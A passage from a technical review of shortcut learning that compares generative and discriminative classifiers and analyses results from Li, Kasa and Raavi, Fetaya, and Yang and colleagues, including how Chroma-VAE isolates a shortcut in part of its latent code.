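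The size of the noise determines how large the weights must be to memorise the training examples. If each noise feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.6, a noise vector's squared length would be only about 10, and memorising all 32 examples would require weights with a squared length of 3.1. Using the core feature would then require smaller weights. Under the same approximation with B = 1, logistic regression would classify nearly all new examples correctly in both groups.

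It is less clear why LDA does so well with so few examples. The weights derived above assume that the covariance matrix is known. For 1,026 features, that matrix has 526,851 separate entries. An estimate from 16 examples has no inverse, so an implementation needs a substitute such as a pseudoinverse, and the weights then depend partly on that choice. Li and colleagues write that they "suspect" the variance of the core feature is the most important factor. Raising σ reversed the result, which supports this, but they don't prove how the preference for consistent features persists with so little data.

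### What the theory of small samples covers

Ng and Jordan's result that a generative classifier can need far fewer examples than a discriminative one doesn't explain this, because it applies to naive Bayes. Naive Bayes estimates each feature separately, so it avoids the half-million covariance entries that LDA has to estimate.

More recent theory has strengthened Ng and Jordan's result without extending it to LDA. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves it for more than two classes. Its proof uses the logistic loss that people actually minimise, whereas Ng and Jordan assumed that logistic regression could minimise the number of errors directly, which isn't practical. The gap between the two methods is still log n examples against n, where n is the number of features.

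Like Ng and Jordan, Zheng and colleagues assume that the total information separating any two classes grows in proportion to the number of features. Li and colleagues' data break this assumption because only two features carry any information, so each added noise feature lowers the average information per feature. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, halving that average roughly quadruples the number of examples that naive Bayes needs.

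The assumption may be more realistic for the features that a large pretrained network extracts. Zheng and colleagues froze seven such networks and trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on their features for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in every case, but it was more accurate than logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of them, mostly with networks that had learned from labels or captions. The study measured how quickly each method learns and didn't test for shortcuts, and either method could quickly learn to rely on an image's background.

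### The phase diagrams

Li and colleagues then mapped which method wins across a wide range of settings, in what they call generalisation phase diagrams. The name comes from the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure. All the diagrams use 32 training examples and about a thousand features, and each fixes σ and varies B and the noise variance. The diagrams have four regions.

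| Region | Better in distribution | Better under shift | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LDA | LDA | High noise |
| 2 | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Low noise |
| 3 | Logistic regression | LDA | Moderate noise and a strong enough shortcut |
| 4 | LDA | Logistic regression | Almost nowhere |

How easily logistic regression can memorise the training data explains its results. With low noise, memorising is hard, so it learns the core feature. With high noise, it memorises so much that it does badly on any new data. At intermediate noise levels, a strong shortcut keeps its average accuracy up but greatly lowers its accuracy on the minority. LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise as σ increases from one map to the next.

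Li and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. They add that B and the noise variance have no upper limit, so generative classifiers should do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger. This prediction holds for small samples with a consistent core feature, but at σ = 0.6 with unlimited data, logistic regression does better at every value of B and every noise level.

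### Placing real datasets on the map

Of the five benchmarks, Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in region 1, CelebA and CivilComments in region 3, and Camelyon17 on the border between the two regions.

This is circular as an explanation of the benchmark results. Li and colleagues say that B and the noise variance are hard to measure in a real dataset, and they place each dataset according to which classifier won. The two comparisons have four possible outcomes, and the map has a region for each, so any benchmark would have fitted somewhere. The placements also leave some room for judgement. Camelyon17 is on the border because Li and colleagues treat its in-distribution accuracies as similar, though the generative classifier's was 3.1 points higher.

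None of the five benchmarks falls in region 4, which is also nearly empty in the simulations. This supports the model only weakly, because five datasets are few and the real classifiers are deep networks trained on thousands of examples or more, while the simulated ones are linear and trained on 32.

The model would explain more if it predicted results in advance. Fading the backgrounds in Waterbirds would lower B and should help the discriminative classifier more than the generative one. Blurring the birds by varying amounts would make the core feature less consistent and should hurt the generative classifier more. Both experiments are feasible because researchers can cut out the birds and edit them separately from the backgrounds.

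Results on CivilComments cast doubt on the mapping. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues compared pretrained language models on this dataset and found that the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on the worst group, which would move CivilComments from region 3 to region 2. If a dataset's position changes with the choice of models, it doesn't depend on the data alone. The toy model is also a reason to expect trouble with this dataset. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so the words that make a comment toxic probably predict its label less consistently than a bird's appearance predicts its species.

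### The objective or the fitting procedure

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues object that LDA and logistic regression also differ in how they fit their weights. LDA uses an exact formula that suits normally distributed data, while logistic regression finds its weights by gradual optimisation and may settle on poor ones when there are many features and few examples. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the fitting method. The objection is largely right, though LDA's assumption of normality holds only for the core and noise features, not for the shortcut.

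A standard result about LDA makes the problem worse. Suppose a discriminative method fits the labels +1 and −1 directly by least squares, without modelling the input at all. Write m for half the difference between the class means. With equally common classes, the overall covariance of the features is Σ + mm^⊤, and the least-squares weights are

$$(\Sigma + mm^\top)^{-1} m = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} m}{1 + m^\top \Sigma^{-1} m}$$

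The fraction's denominator is a number, so if Σ has an inverse, these weights point in the same direction as LDA's and classify every example identically. Squared error therefore produces the preference for consistent features without a generative model, because it penalises margins above 1 as well as those below.

Puli and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for discriminative classifiers, which is to give training examples equal margins. The main difference in their data is that the core feature never varies within a class. They prove that when there are more examples than features, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use the core feature alone. When they trained a neural network on a version of the task, ordinary training gave worse than chance accuracy on the shifted test data, while their modified losses reached 100%.

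Their guarantee doesn't cover 32 examples with a thousand features, where many classifiers give equal margins, including some that memorise the noise. But when there are more examples than features, changing the discriminative loss can bring the same benefit as switching to a generative classifier.

Separating the two explanations requires comparing a generative and a discriminative model of similar size, trained by the same procedure. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues did this with small neural networks on similar artificial data and found that the generative network relied more on the shortcut. They write that there is still no unifying theory of when generative modelling reduces or amplifies shortcut reliance.

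## Where generative classifiers also take the shortcut

Three years before Li and colleagues published their benchmark results, Yang and colleagues found that a generative model alone doesn't stop a classifier from using a shortcut. They mostly tested hybrid models, and the shortcuts in their data were so reliable that even a perfect model of the training data would have used them. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues challenge Li and colleagues more directly. Kasa's group tested label-first language models on CivilComments and got the opposite result to Li's.

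### VAEs and reversed colours

Yang and colleagues trained on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time and whose shape matched it 75% of the time, then reversed the colours for the test. Their hybrid VAE learned to reconstruct the image and predict the label together, and its classifier took the latent code as input. They built another classifier by training a VAE on images without labels and then training a separate network on its codes.

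| Classifier | Accuracy, colours as in training | Accuracy, colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| Hybrid VAE | 89.0% | 13.2% |
| Classifier on an independently trained VAE | 89.7% | 11.4% |
| Always following the colour (calculated) | 90% | 10% |
| Network trained on black-and-white images | 60.8% | 65.6% |

When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is right three times as often (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075). The best possible classifier for the training data therefore follows the colour on every image. Both VAE classifiers come closer to this classifier than ERM does, so their lower scores on reversed colours may only mean that they fitted the training distribution better.

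The independently trained VAE never received labels, so its training didn't favour features that predict them. The network trained on its codes still used the colour. A code that describes the whole image therefore doesn't prevent shortcut learning if an ordinary discriminative classifier is trained on it.

Li and colleagues got a similar result for hybrid models on text, where training on the comment as well as the label didn't help if the label came last.

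### The class-conditional VAE

Only one of Yang and colleagues' models is a generative classifier in the strict sense, a VAE trained to model p(x|y). They tested it on the CelebA portraits with the blue square, which appeared only on blond portraits in the training set. A perfect model of the training data would classify any portrait with the square as blond. The table gives percentage accuracy on three versions of the test set.

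| Classifier | Square on every blond portrait | No squares | Square on every non-blond portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.83 | 90.90 | 4.45 |
| Hybrid VAE | 99.65 | 89.47 | 4.69 |
| Classifier on an independently trained VAE | 99.64 | 91.49 | 9.86 |
| Class-conditional VAE | 93.52 | 61.19 | 3.95 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that class-conditional models do just as poorly as hybrids. But 61.19% without any squares is worse than a classifier would score by ignoring the image and always answering "not blond". That would score at least 86%, which follows from ERM's scores of 90.90% and 4.45% on the last two test sets. Blond portraits have no square in either set, so ERM's correct answers on them count towards both scores and contribute at most 4.45 points to each. Non-blond portraits must therefore supply at least 86.45 of the 90.90 points, so they make up at least 86% of the test set.

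The class-conditional VAE's scores are also inconsistent. Non-blond portraits have no square in either of the first two test sets, so a model's scores on those sets can differ only because of the blond portraits, which make up at most 14% of the total. The two scores should therefore differ by at most 14 points, as they do for every other classifier Yang and colleagues tested, but the VAE's differ by 32. Either one of the VAE's figures is wrong or they used different test portraits for it, so its result is weak evidence about how a good class-conditional model would behave.

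### A few bits among thousands

A well-trained generative model can also be a poor classifier, because the label accounts for so little of the input. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, which studied adversarial attacks and unusual inputs. The argument applies to shortcuts too.

They used flow models, which turn an image into a latent code through reversible steps and can therefore compute its exact likelihood. On CIFAR-10, a flow model needed 3.47 bits for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, or about 10,700 bits per image. The label, one of ten equally common classes, carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. A model that ignored the label would score only about 0.03% worse.

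The flow model classified 56.8% of test images correctly. Fetaya and colleagues added a classification loss and gave it 3,072 times the weight of the image's log-likelihood. Accuracy rose to 83.2%, but each image took about 200 more bits to describe. The model did much better on MNIST, reaching 96.9% without the extra loss, because the digits have plain black backgrounds and the label determines most of the pixels.

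However, the extra loss is discriminative, and its gradient shrinks once a shortcut fits the majority. Yang and colleagues' hybrid VAE also gives its classification loss extra weight, because the image term would otherwise dominate. Improving a generative model's classification this way brings back the discriminative training it was supposed to replace.

The argument also shows how modelling errors can affect a decision. Write p for the true distribution and q for the model's, and let $e_y$ be the model's error under label y, so that $e_y = \log q(x \mid y) - \log p(x \mid y)$. For two labels, a and b,

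$$\log\frac{q(x \mid a)}{q(x \mid b)} = \log\frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)} + (e_a - e_b)$$

An error that is the same under both labels cancels out. An error that differs between them can decide the answer even if it is tiny compared with the whole score. To be 99.999% sure of one class out of ten, a classifier needs a lead of only about 20 bits over each of the others. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as 6, which is the same lead in powers of ten.)

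Errors of this kind can strengthen a shortcut. The Waterbirds training set has land backgrounds behind thousands of landbirds but only 56 waterbirds, so a model may predict forests less well under "waterbird". Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 5,000 bits to describe a forest under "landbird" and 1% more under "waterbird". The forest then counts as 50 bits of evidence for "landbird", when the correct amount is log₂(0.95/0.05), or 4.2 bits. A network that applies what it has learned about forests to both labels would have a smaller error. Li and colleagues' result on Waterbirds suggests that their diffusion model shares this knowledge between labels fairly well.

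Fetaya and colleagues' results make it doubtful that a generative classifier would recognise a waterbird in a forest as unusual and decline to answer. The gap between an image's likelihood under the right label and under the most likely wrong one was much smaller than the normal variation in likelihood between images. They also blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, and every blend passed a likelihood threshold that rejected 21% of real test images.

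To find out why, they put MNIST digits on greyscale CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The digits were as easy to classify as before, and with the extra classification loss the model still got 98% right. But it now treated blends as real images, which the MNIST model had almost never done. So the cause was the amount of variation unrelated to the label. The backgrounds were random, so this experiment doesn't test shortcuts.

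More recent models have made the problem less severe. The diffusion classifier that Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50, without an extra classification loss. One likely reason is that the usual diffusion loss gives less weight to fine detail than the exact likelihood does, so more of the score depends on the objects in the picture.

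### Matched networks on artificial data

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on data like those in Li and colleagues' Gaussian model, but with only 2 to 64 noise features. They compared an ordinary discriminative network with MADE, a generative network that predicts each feature from the label and the features before it. They gave both networks two hidden layers of 128 units and trained them with the same optimiser and stopping rule, over five random seeds. In the main setup, the discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and MADE had 18,440, though MADE's count includes connections that are switched off by design.

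The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, while MADE learned a curved one that favoured the majority. MADE did worse overall and on the worst group, even with more data. As the number of noise features grew, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's dropped only slightly. When the core feature became more informative, the discriminative network improved but MADE barely changed.

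Kasa, Raavi and colleagues avoided LDA partly because its assumptions suit this kind of data too well, but the assumptions of their version of MADE suit it poorly. Under each label, the shortcut's values form two clusters, a large one where the shortcut agrees with the label and a small one where it doesn't. Their MADE models those values with a single bell curve. The same assumption doubled the shortcut's influence in LDA, and the discriminative network doesn't require it. A generative network that could represent two clusters would give a fairer comparison.

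MADE also seems to have fitted the data poorly. The core feature follows a bell curve under each label, so a well-trained MADE could model it exactly, and its accuracy should rise when that feature becomes more informative. If the fall to chance is on data like the training data, it doesn't indicate shortcut learning, because the shortcut alone would give 90% accuracy there.

They repeated the comparison with two transformers that differed only in their objective and in which features each position could use. The discriminative transformer again did better on the worst group. But the generative one, like the earlier generative classifier, modelled each feature with a single bell curve, so it had the same limitation.

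### Film reviews in two styles

To create a shortcut in real language, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, rewrite each sentence in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In training, they linked slang to positive sentences and Shakespearean English to negative ones, varying the strength of the link from 50/50, where style doesn't predict sentiment, to 90/10. At test time, they assigned the styles at random.

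The experiment compared BERT, a discriminative model that reads the text in both directions, with a label-first GPT-2. At 90/10, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2, and the gap grew steadily as the link got stronger. BERT clearly used the shortcut too, since 27% is worse than guessing.

The reported overall accuracy, about 90% for both models, can't come from a test with random styles. Such a test has four groups of roughly equal size, so a model that gets one group completely wrong can score at most about 75% overall. A model that used only style would score 90% on sentences that keep the 90/10 link, so the overall figure probably comes from such sentences. If the worst-group figures do too, they are very imprecise. The SST-2 test set that Kasa and colleagues used in their earlier study has 872 sentences, which would leave only about 44 in each minority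 group, and BERT's 27% would be about 12 correct answers.

Even so, near-zero accuracy on one group and 90% overall is what we would expect from a model that follows the style. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% overall. This result is the paper's best evidence of shortcut use in text.

The few-bits argument suggests why a style might be particularly hard for a label-first model. At 90/10, style should add ln 9 = 2.2 to the log ratio between the labels, however long the sentence is. Once the first few words have revealed the style, later words in the same style are predictable under either label, so they should add almost nothing more for style. A model that doesn't fully account for this will add to the ratio again with each word, and an excess of 0.2 per word adds up to 5 over a 25-word sentence. A discriminative model learns the total weight of the style directly,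 and is penalised when it is confidently wrong on the exceptions. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it predicts that label-first models should depend more on style in longer texts.

### The CivilComments table

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues then tested models on CivilComments, where the possible shortcut is the demographic group that a comment mentions. They trained models of three sizes from scratch, with about 3, 30 and 120 million parameters, and also fine-tuned pretrained ones. The label-first GPT-2 did worse than BERT on the worst group at every size. The smallest GPT-2 scored zero on that group, which they describe as a complete failure.

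A simpler explanation for that zero is that the small label-first model always answers "not toxic". The model had an accuracy of 0.886, a worst-group accuracy of 0 and a weighted F1 of 0.833. Weighted F1 scores each class by combining how many of its examples the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class, then averages the scores by class frequency. If 88.6% of the comments are non-toxic, a model that always answers "not toxic" has an accuracy of 0.886. Its F1 is 2 × 0.886 / 1.886 = 0.940 on non-toxic comments and 0 on toxic ones, so its weighted F1 is 0.886 × 0.940 = 0.833. Its worst-group accuracy is 0 because it gets every toxic comment wrong.

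The small masked language model, which is pseudo-generative, has exactly the same three scores. In their earlier study, Kasa and colleagues found that one-layer models other than the discriminative encoder mostly performed trivially. So this zero almost certainly arose because the model gave every input the same answer, regardless of demographic group.

If 88.6% of comments are non-toxic, we can calculate the share of toxic comments each model caught from its accuracy and weighted F1, which the paper does not do. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with that share in brackets. Because the published scores are rounded, the calculated shares could be off by up to about three percentage points.

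| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% (49%) | 43.3% (54%) | 42.2% (50%) | 44.8% (56%) |
| Label-first GPT-2 | 0% (0%) | 27.1% (32%) | 36.7% (43%) | 32.8% (37%) |
| Label-last GPT-2 | 3.8% (11%) | 52.9% (63%) | 54.0% (60%) | 40.6% (54%) |
| Masked language model | 0% (0%) | 48.3% (61%) | 44.2% (60%) | 50.0% (61%) |

The two figures rise and fall together. The worst group must consist of toxic comments, because all these models classify the great majority of non-toxic comments correctly. A model that rarely labels comments toxic will therefore have low worst-group accuracy whether or not it uses the demographic group.

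Reliance on the shortcut should appear as a gap between toxic comments in general and the worst group of them. This gap is 8 to 11 points for BERT and 4 to 6 points for the three label-first models that didn't collapse. The label-first models catch fewer toxic comments overall, but nothing in the table suggests that they depend more than BERT on which group a comment mentions.

### Opposite results on the same dataset

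On CivilComments, the label-first model had the highest worst-group accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment and the lowest in Kasa, Raavi and colleagues'. For the second experiment, the table shows the medium-sized models, which are closest in size to Li and colleagues' models and, like them, started from random weights. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Li and colleagues: accuracy | Li and colleagues: worst group | Kasa, Raavi and colleagues: accuracy | Kasa, Raavi and colleagues: worst group |
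|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 91.4 | 35.7 | 91.7 | 43.3 |
| Label last | 91.7 | 35.4 | 91.6 | 52.9 |
| Label first | 79.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 | 27.1 |

The label-first results most likely differ because the two models have different decision thresholds, meaning how much evidence it takes for a model to label a comment toxic. If both papers report plain accuracy on a similar mix of comments, Li and colleagues' label-first model is wrong on 20.2% of them. Only 11.4% of comments are toxic, so at least 8.8% of all comments are non-toxic but flagged by the model. The calculation behind the bracketed figures puts that share at about 2.5% for Kasa, Raavi and colleagues' model. Flagging more comments raises accuracy on toxic groups and lowers overall accuracy, which matches the difference between the two models' results.

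One possible source of this difference is the class prior. Li and colleagues' text classifier uses equal priors. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues write that they also assume equal priors, but their formula includes the probability of the label token. If their code does too, the true class frequencies add ln(0.886/0.114), or about 2.05, to the log-odds of "not toxic". The collapsed model is weak evidence that this happened. With equal priors, a model that had learned no connection between label and text would give both labels almost the same score, so it would be unlikely to answer "not toxic" every time. It could still do so if it predicted text slightly worse under the rarer label.

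The papers also used different metrics to select models. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic comments half of the total weight. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues chose checkpoints by weighted F1, which gives toxic comments about a ninth of the total weight. Weighted F1 therefore favours models that predict "toxic" less often, which pushes their results in the observed direction.

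Pretraining can't explain the conflict, since every model in the comparison started from random weights. When Kasa, Raavi and colleagues did use pretrained weights, the label-first model had lower worst-group accuracy than the large model trained from scratch.

Chance may account for part of the disagreement. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues ran each text model with a single random seed, and Li and colleagues report no error ranges. Worst-group accuracy can vary a lot even when the other scores don't. The large label-last GPT-2 and the large masked language model have identical accuracy and weighted F1, but their worst-group accuracies are 54.0% and 44.2%. That 9.8-point difference is larger than BERT's 5.5-point lead over the label-first model at that size.

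The threshold doesn't clearly explain the label-last results. Accuracy is almost the same in both papers, while worst-group accuracy differs by 17.5 points. Two models can reach the same accuracy with different mixtures of missed toxic comments and false alarms, but Li and colleagues don't report the F1 scores that would show whether that happened here.

A fairly small experiment could settle most of this. It would train one architecture with each of the three objectives, using several seeds, and record each model's score for "toxic" relative to "not toxic" on every test comment. The experimenters would then adjust the models' thresholds until all of them flagged the same share of non-toxic comments, and compare accuracy on each group of toxic comments. If the label-first model still led on the worst group, Li and colleagues' explanation would gain strong support. If its lead disappeared,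 the threshold had produced it. If it fell behind, and especially if it had the largest gap in accuracy between the worst group and toxic comments overall, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues would be right about the shortcut.

This would take new training runs, since Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used a different architecture for their discriminative model and only one seed for each text model. Neither group has published such a comparison, and no one seems to have published a reply to Kasa, Raavi and colleagues.

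## How Chroma-VAE isolates a shortcut in part of the latent code

The hybrid VAE that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured digits relied on colour even more than ERM did. Their remedy, Chroma-VAE, is also a hybrid VAE, but it uses only one part of the latent code to predict the label. The shortcut should collect in that part, and a second classifier then uses the rest of the code.

### The VAE objective

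In the standard design, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the encoder gives each dimension of the code a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every image. It then draws the value z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the values drawn. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

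Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image x, and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images for the code z. The prior p(z) is a standard normal distribution in each dimension and is the same for all images. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior. Their sum is never smaller than −log p(x), so minimising it raises a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood.

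For one dimension, the KL term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A latent dimension that ignores the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and adds nothing to the KL penalty. Suppose another dimension records whether a digit is red or green, with a mean of +1 for red and −1 for green, and a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. It adds 1.25 in natural-log units, or 1.8 bits, to the penalty for every image.

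*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) gives a short proof that the KL term, averaged over images, is the information the code carries about the image plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. In the colour example, nearly 1 bit of the 1.8 is information. The rest is mismatch, because the codes form two narrow peaks while the prior is a bell curve.

The total penalty is a sum over dimensions, and each dimension adds a penalty for its own information about the image (*Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders*, 2018). A VAE that records the colour in two dimensions therefore incurs a penalty of 3.6 bits, although the second copy adds almost no information. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measures this redundancy with a separate term, the total correlation, which is zero only if the dimensions are statistically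 independent. Chroma-VAE relies on the penalty for redundancy to keep a second copy of the shortcut out of the part of the latent code it uses for classification.

### Two stages of training

Chroma-VAE divides the code into two subspaces, z₁ and z₂. Training has two stages.

1. The encoder, the decoder and a first classifier train together. The decoder reconstructs the image from z₁ and z₂, while the classifier predicts the label from the means of z₁ alone. The loss is the VAE objective plus the classifier's cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight.
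2. The encoder stops changing. A second classifier trains on the means of z₂, and its predictions are the ones the method uses. The first classifier has no further role.

The table shows which parts each term can change in the first stage.

| Part of the model | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Yes | No | No |
| First classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Encoder's output weights for z₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the means |
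| Encoder's output weights for z₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encoder layers that feed both outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters because the separation isn't complete. Yang and colleagues' encoders pass an image through shared convolutional layers before computing z₁ and z₂. The label loss can therefore make the layers that feed z₂ better at detecting the shortcut. It doesn't train z₂ to use what those layers detect, but it doesn't prevent z₂ from using it.

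In the second stage, the label loss trains only the second classifier. If it also trained the encoder, the encoder would learn to put the shortcut in z₂, and the result would be an ordinary classifier.

### Why the shortcut should end up in z₁

The coloured digits make the argument concrete. The dataset comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which builds it in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other.
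2. A random quarter of the labels change to the other class. A classifier that uses only the shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time.
3. Each digit becomes red or green according to its new label, with a fixed rate of exceptions. In Yang and colleagues' training set the rate is 10%, and in their OOD test set it is 90%.

The original version has two training sets, one with 10% exceptions and one with 20%. A method can compare them to detect that the link between colour and label isn't stable. Yang and colleagues train on only one set, so this comparison isn't possible.

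Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, so it carries 0.53 of the one bit needed to know the label. Shape agrees 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bits. The next table compares where the model could store colour, using the penalty of 1.8 bits per copy from above. Its figures apply when z₁ holds nothing else about the label and the label loss has a weight of 1.

| Where the colour is stored | KL cost | Label loss | Total | Can the decoder restore the colour? |
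|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| z₂ only | 1.8 | 1.00 | 2.80 | Yes |
| z₁ only | 1.8 | 0.47 | 2.27 | Yes |
| Both | 3.6 | 0.47 | 4.07 | Yes |

Leaving the colour out gives the lowest total here, but the decoder would then get the colour wrong on half the images, which would raise the reconstruction loss by far more than it lowers this total. Of the other three options, storing the colour only in z₁ has the lowest total.

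Two separate terms in the objective produce this result. The label loss favours encoding the shortcut in z₁ rather than z₂, and a larger weight on that loss strengthens this effect. Only the KL term discourages a second copy of the shortcut in z₂, and raising the weight of the label loss does not make it do so more strongly. No part of the objective directly penalises z₂ for predicting the label or containing the shortcut.

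The decoder receives a noisy value of the colour, which a second copy would make more precise. The encoder can get the same precision with fewer bits by reducing the noise in the dimension it already uses. Halving that dimension's variance takes about half a bit, compared with 1.8 bits for a new copy. A fully optimised model should therefore avoid duplicates. In practice, though, a saving of one or two bits is small next to the number of bits needed to reconstruct an image, and training may never find it.

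The second classifier only works if z₂ keeps the shape. Colour and shape together carry 0.60 bits about the label, so once z₁ contains the colour, the shape adds only 0.07 bits. Adding it changes the confidence in the best guess, but never the guess itself. The first classifier therefore gains little from the shape, but if z₁ has enough room, moving the shape there would still lower the label loss slightly without increasing the KL term.

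It also helps that a digit takes many details to draw. Even if z₁ recorded whether the digit is above 4, the decoder would still need the digit's strokes and slant, and a classifier could work out the digit from those. For the same reason, the method should work less well when the shortcut itself takes many details to draw, as a forest background does.

### Results on the coloured digits

Yang and colleagues used a 32-dimensional latent code, with 8 dimensions for z₁ and 24 for z₂. Their best second classifier was k-nearest-neighbour, which finds the training codes closest to the new one and predicts the most common label among them.

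The first two columns of numbers below are the published accuracies. Colour matches the label on 90% of the ID test images and 10% of the OOD ones, and nothing else differs, so we can calculate accuracy on matching and non-matching images from the two scores. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | ID | OOD | Colour matches the label | Colour doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-VAE, z₁ | 89.0 | 14.5 | 98.3 | 5.2 |
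| Chroma-VAE, z₂ | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| JTT | 63.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 63.9 |

The z₁ classifier almost always follows the colour. The z₂ classifier is equally accurate whether or not the colour matches, and comes within three percentage points of the 75% ceiling. It was trained on data where using the colour would have given 90% accuracy, so it presumably would have used the colour if z₂ had made that easy.

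Chroma-VAE also beats Yang and colleagues' network trained on black-and-white images, which scored 60.8% ID and 65.6% OOD, but that network is a poor baseline. Its two scores should be about equal, because it receives no colour and the digits and labels follow the same distribution in both tests. If each test uses the standard 10,000 MNIST digits, a gap of 4.8 points is far too large to come from chance in the choice of images. The network trained on grey images in *Invariant Risk Minimization* reached 73.0% on the reversed colours. Chroma-VAE therefore does about as well as a competent network without access to colour, which is the best result we could expect here.

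JTT's scores show no reliance on colour either, so its nine-point deficit must have another cause. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and a flexible network can do badly by memorising the wrong ones. Chroma-VAE's k-nearest-neighbour classifier averages over √N neighbours, about 245 if N is the full 60,000 training digits, so the wrong labels largely cancel out. Some of Chroma-VAE's lead over JTT may come from this averaging rather than from the split code. Running a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on grey images would show how much.

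*Invariant Risk Minimization* reached 66.9% accuracy on the reversed colours by comparing the two training sets. Chroma-VAE did better with less information about which feature would fail, but it relies on the assumption that the shortcut is the most compact way to predict the label, which is true of colour by construction.

### Partial reconstructions

Yang and colleagues check what each subspace holds by keeping one part of an image's code, replacing the other with random values and decoding the result. They call these images partial reconstructions. Whatever stays the same across several draws must come from the part they kept.

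Keeping z₁ preserved the colour of the original image while the digit varied, and keeping z₂ preserved the digit while its colour varied between red and green. In a CelebA task where smiling was the shortcut, images generated from a non-smiling face never showed a smile when z₁ was kept, but sometimes did when z₂ was kept.

Partial reconstructions can help a developer find an unsuspected shortcut by looking for whatever stays constant when only z₁ is kept. They can also be used to train an ordinary image classifier, since the shortcut should no longer be linked to the label in images made from the real z₂ and random z₁. This allows the use of deep image networks, which can't take a short list of latent values as input in the usual way.

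But these pictures can't rule out a weak copy of the shortcut in z₂. The decoder always receives both parts of the code during training, so if z₁ contains a clear signal for the colour and z₂ a weak one, the decoder can rely only on the signal in z₁. The colour would then vary with the random z₁, as expected, but a classifier trained on z₂ could still use the weak signal.

In a more direct check, they reversed the colour of every training image and measured how far the mean of each latent dimension moved. The means moved less in z₂ than in z₁, but they did move. Small movements hardly affect a nearest-neighbour classifier, because it depends on distances between codes, but a neural network can multiply a small difference by a large weight. This might be another reason why the nearest-neighbour classifier worked better.

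The results on the CelebA portraits with the blue square suggest more clearly that isolation can be incomplete. Yang and colleagues tested their classifiers on the three versions of the test set described earlier, along with a reference classifier they call invariant.

| Classifier | Square on every blond portrait | No squares | Square on every non-blond portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant reference | 95.58% | 94.57% | 92.07% |
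| JTT | 99.62% | 92.76% | 6.52% |
| Chroma-VAE, z₁ | 99.64% | 92.33% | 6.03% |
| Chroma-VAE, z₂ | 95.57% | 91.82% | 87.24% |

The z₂ classifier did much better than ERM on the last set, where ERM scored 4.45%. Yang and colleagues note that this classifier matches the reference on the first set, and infer that it gained nothing from the square. They attribute its lower scores on the other two sets to useful features that ended up in z₁.

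The scores don't support the first part of that reading. The first two test sets differ only in the squares on blond portraits, which make up less than 14% of the total. Removing those squares lowered the z₂ classifier's overall accuracy by 3.75 points, so its accuracy on blond portraits must have fallen by at least 27 points. The same calculation for the reference gives a fall of about 7 points. Some information about the square evidently remained in z₂, and the classifier used it. The 87.24% is also less impressive than it looks, since always answering "not blond" would give at least 86.45% on that set.

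### The two settings and the weight on the KL term

Chroma-VAE has two main settings, the total number of latent dimensions and the fraction that belongs to z₁. On the coloured digits, Yang and colleagues tried totals of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and fractions of a quarter, a half and three quarters. With few dimensions, the reconstructions were poor. With more dimensions and a small z₁, z₁ encoded the colour and z₂ encoded the digit. A larger z₁ also encoded the digit, which left little in z₂ that could predict the label.

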